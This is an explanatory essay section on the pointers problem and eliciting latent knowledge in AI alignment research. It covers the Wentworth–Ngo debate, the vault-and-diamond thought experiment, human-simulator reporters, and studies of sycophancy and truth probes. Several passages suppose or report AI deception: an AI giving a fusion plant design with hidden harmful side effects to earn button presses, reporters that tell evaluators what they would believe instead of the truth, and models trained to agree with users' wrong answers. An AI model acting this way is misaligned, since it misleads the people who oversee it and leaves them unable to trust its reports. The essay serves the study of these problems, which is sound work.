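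### Is understanding enough?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, and what they would want those words to refer to if they were wiser and their concepts were more coherent. People could then pick out the right variable in the AI's model just by describing it in English. Ngo thought this would solve the pointers problem as Wentworth had defined it, leaving a separate "motivation problem" of making the AI care about that variable.

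Wentworth replied that an AI can know what someone means without doing it. Suppose a developer trains an AI to maximize how often the developer presses a button, then promises to press the button in return for a design for a fusion power plant. Even if the AI knows exactly what the developer wants, it will be willing to supply a design with harmful side effects, as long as the developer won't notice them until after pressing the button. Wentworth thinks that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, the developer still has to know which variable it is, or have some other way to build a training signal around it.

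Ngo replied with an example in which a person and an alien discuss human happiness until they fully agree on what it is, but the alien doesn't care about it at all. That seems a very different problem from helping a child who believes in ghosts. Ngo also worried that if a pointer has to be good enough to make an AI act, what counts as a pointer will depend on the AI. One alien might obey any clear sentence, another might need rewards, and a third might need brain surgery. Wentworth thought that in all these cases, someone has to make sure that the method picks out the intended thing and nothing else.

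This dispute is partly about where to draw the boundary between two problems. Ngo's division is useful because the problems call for different research. A theory of translation would not solve the problem of the indifferent alien, and a perfectly obedient AI would still not know what to do about the ghost. But the division assumes that the AI understands people in the right sense, and two other readers questioned that assumption.

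One suggestion is that an AI and a person could use the same words for different things, just as "gravity" has meant different things in successive theories of physics. The AI's concept of a fusion power plant might cover only what makes fusion efficient, while the person's also includes being safe to live near. Both concepts could fit every plant built so far, yet only the AI's would fit the one it was designing.

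The other reader distinguished two meanings of "understand". An AI might know which things in its own model correspond to a person's concepts, or it might only be very good at predicting what the person will say and do when they hear certain words. It isn't obvious that getting better at prediction would ever lead to the first kind of understanding.

### Two ways to answer the same questions

A year after Wentworth's essay, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, posed a research problem based on much the same distinction. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that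 video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering, so the natural solution is to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The researchers would train an extra part of the AI, the reporter, to answer such questions. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, the *direct translator*, works out what the AI's model implies about the diamond and puts that in human terms. The other, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. For Ana's letters, the two reporters would answer as follows.

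| Situation | Can Ana supply the right answer for training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy friend, honest cheerful letter | Yes, after a visit | Happy | Happy |
| Unhappy friend, honest gloomy letter | Yes, after a visit | Unhappy | Unhappy |
| Unhappy friend, undetectable forgery | No | Unhappy | Happy |

Ana's training answers can't distinguish the two reporters if they are all correct, and they favor the wrong reporter if some are incorrect. Suppose she labels 1,000 letters and forgeries fool her 10 times. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990.

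Christiano and colleagues tried to fix this by proposing training methods and then looking for a case where each would fail. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, so the label can be right even when an observer would be fooled. But a reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of. That observer would still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but producing knowledge by training an AI may take fewer resources than turning that knowledge into explanations. People could instead adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might contain nothing recognizable as a diamond, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

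Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers favoring simpler reporters. A human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, but its size depends only on the person's model of the world, whereas a direct translator may have to grow with the AI's model. If the AI's model describes the world in terms of atoms, the rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than a simulation of someone watching the video. This is a problem for any proposal that trusts a map between models because the map is simple.

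Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. They considered only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argued that honest answers to these may be enough to use AI safely. If they are right, a helper may not need to settle what Ana means by happiness, because it could tell her what has happened to her friend and let her judge. But limiting the questions this way excludes the hardest cases in Wentworth's account, where it is unclear what a true answer would be.

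### What feedback can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that the ambiguity in the training data is a general problem. It calls an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, a training method that does not distinguish among AIs that perform perfectly in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator.

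The theorem doesn't rule out methods that do have a preference, for example because they inspect the AI's internal activity. It also doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator in practice. More importantly for Ana, the proof assumes that the AI and the world have the same variables, and that developers and the AI share a language for naming them. Friedl and colleagues say that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer. Eliciting latent knowledge would therefore be difficult even if the pointers problem were solved.

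A small experiment illustrates the uncertainty. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained models to check a user's answers to one-digit addition problems. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied and was sometimes higher than the reward for correcting it. Some models also saw a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers told these models that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a setting the models had never seen. The labeled models then accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels.

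That average covers nine labeled runs that differed only in their random starting point. In six of them the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it kept flattering the user. The researchers also knew the right answers and used them to calculate the rewards, which nobody could do for the happiness of Ana's friend.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also try to bypass the reporter and read the AI's knowledge from its internal activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had an early success with this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes, simple detectors that compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They scored each method by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best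 probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful scores, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also gave reason for hope, reporting that probes trained with limited supervision generalize reasonably well. But later tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, exposed a weakness in methods that use either no correct answers or only answers to easy questions. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered their accuracy by less than 5 points.

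This is close to the failure Christiano and colleagues feared, because a method meant to find what is true instead detected what someone believes. When the researchers asked which statements in another set were factually correct, nearly every method's answers followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

The methods were also about as confident in political value judgments, such as whether a policy is right, as in arithmetic. A helper with the same fault might give the widow a confident answer about her husband's ghost when it should report that the question has no clear answer. Canavan and colleagues found no method that worked reliably, though they tested open models from 2024 and newer models may do better.

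### Testing concepts where they come apart

If two concepts agree on every familiar case, more familiar cases won't distinguish them. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) studied this with an invented language. Its words describe 32 scenes that vary in shape, color, motion and number. One word means "red and fast" and another means "an even number", but no word refers to shape. A program had to learn six such words by showing scenes to a speaker and seeing which words the speaker used.

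When the program chose its test scenes at random, 12 of 50 runs ended with at least one undetected wrong translation. In one trial, it translated the word for "red and fast" as "red triangle". When it instead chose scenes on which its remaining guesses differed, none of the 50 runs ended with an undetected error. With a second round of tests for unsettled words, it also learned slightly more words correctly, averaging 4.72 out of six compared with 4.18. If no scene could separate two meanings, it reported both.

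A helper could use the same strategy with Ana. Asking her about a friend who is cheerful this week but dissatisfied with life would reveal more about her concept of happiness than asking about many ordinary cases. However, the program's list of possible meanings included the right one for each of these six words, and the speaker could always tell whether a word applied. The helper's list may not include Ana's concept, and she may have no settled answer for an unusual case.

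### What a fluent model settles

One reader of Wentworth's essay, writing after the release of GPT-4, thought that language models had more or less solved the problem. The reader argued that if such a model is connected to a robot and asked to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table without needing a mathematical definition of butter. This is a strong argument about everyday requests. A model that has learned from human writing is unlikely to lack a concept of happiness entirely, and for ordinary purposes a sentence is now a good compressed pointer to a concept.

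But a human simulator would also pass the butter, and it too needs a good grasp of human concepts. A model could use Ana's concept of happiness only to predict what people will say about her friend, while representing the friend's actual condition in other terms. Fluent conversation can't show whether that concept is connected to the model's representation of the friend's actual condition. A better test would give the model evidence that people lack, such as evidence that a letter is forged.

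Results on whether models express what they believe are encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then checked how well that belief predicted its other responses. When the best models were asked directly for a probability, their answers had over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive power. Weaker models did much worse. Ana can learn a good deal about how a strong model will behave by asking it one question. But the test measures whether a model's answers fit together, so a consistent human simulator could also pass it.

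A model's fluency with a concept is even weaker evidence that the concept refers to anything. Human writing includes plenty of ghost stories, so a model trained on it can probably write about whether the widow's husband is at peace as easily as about whether Ana's friend is happy.
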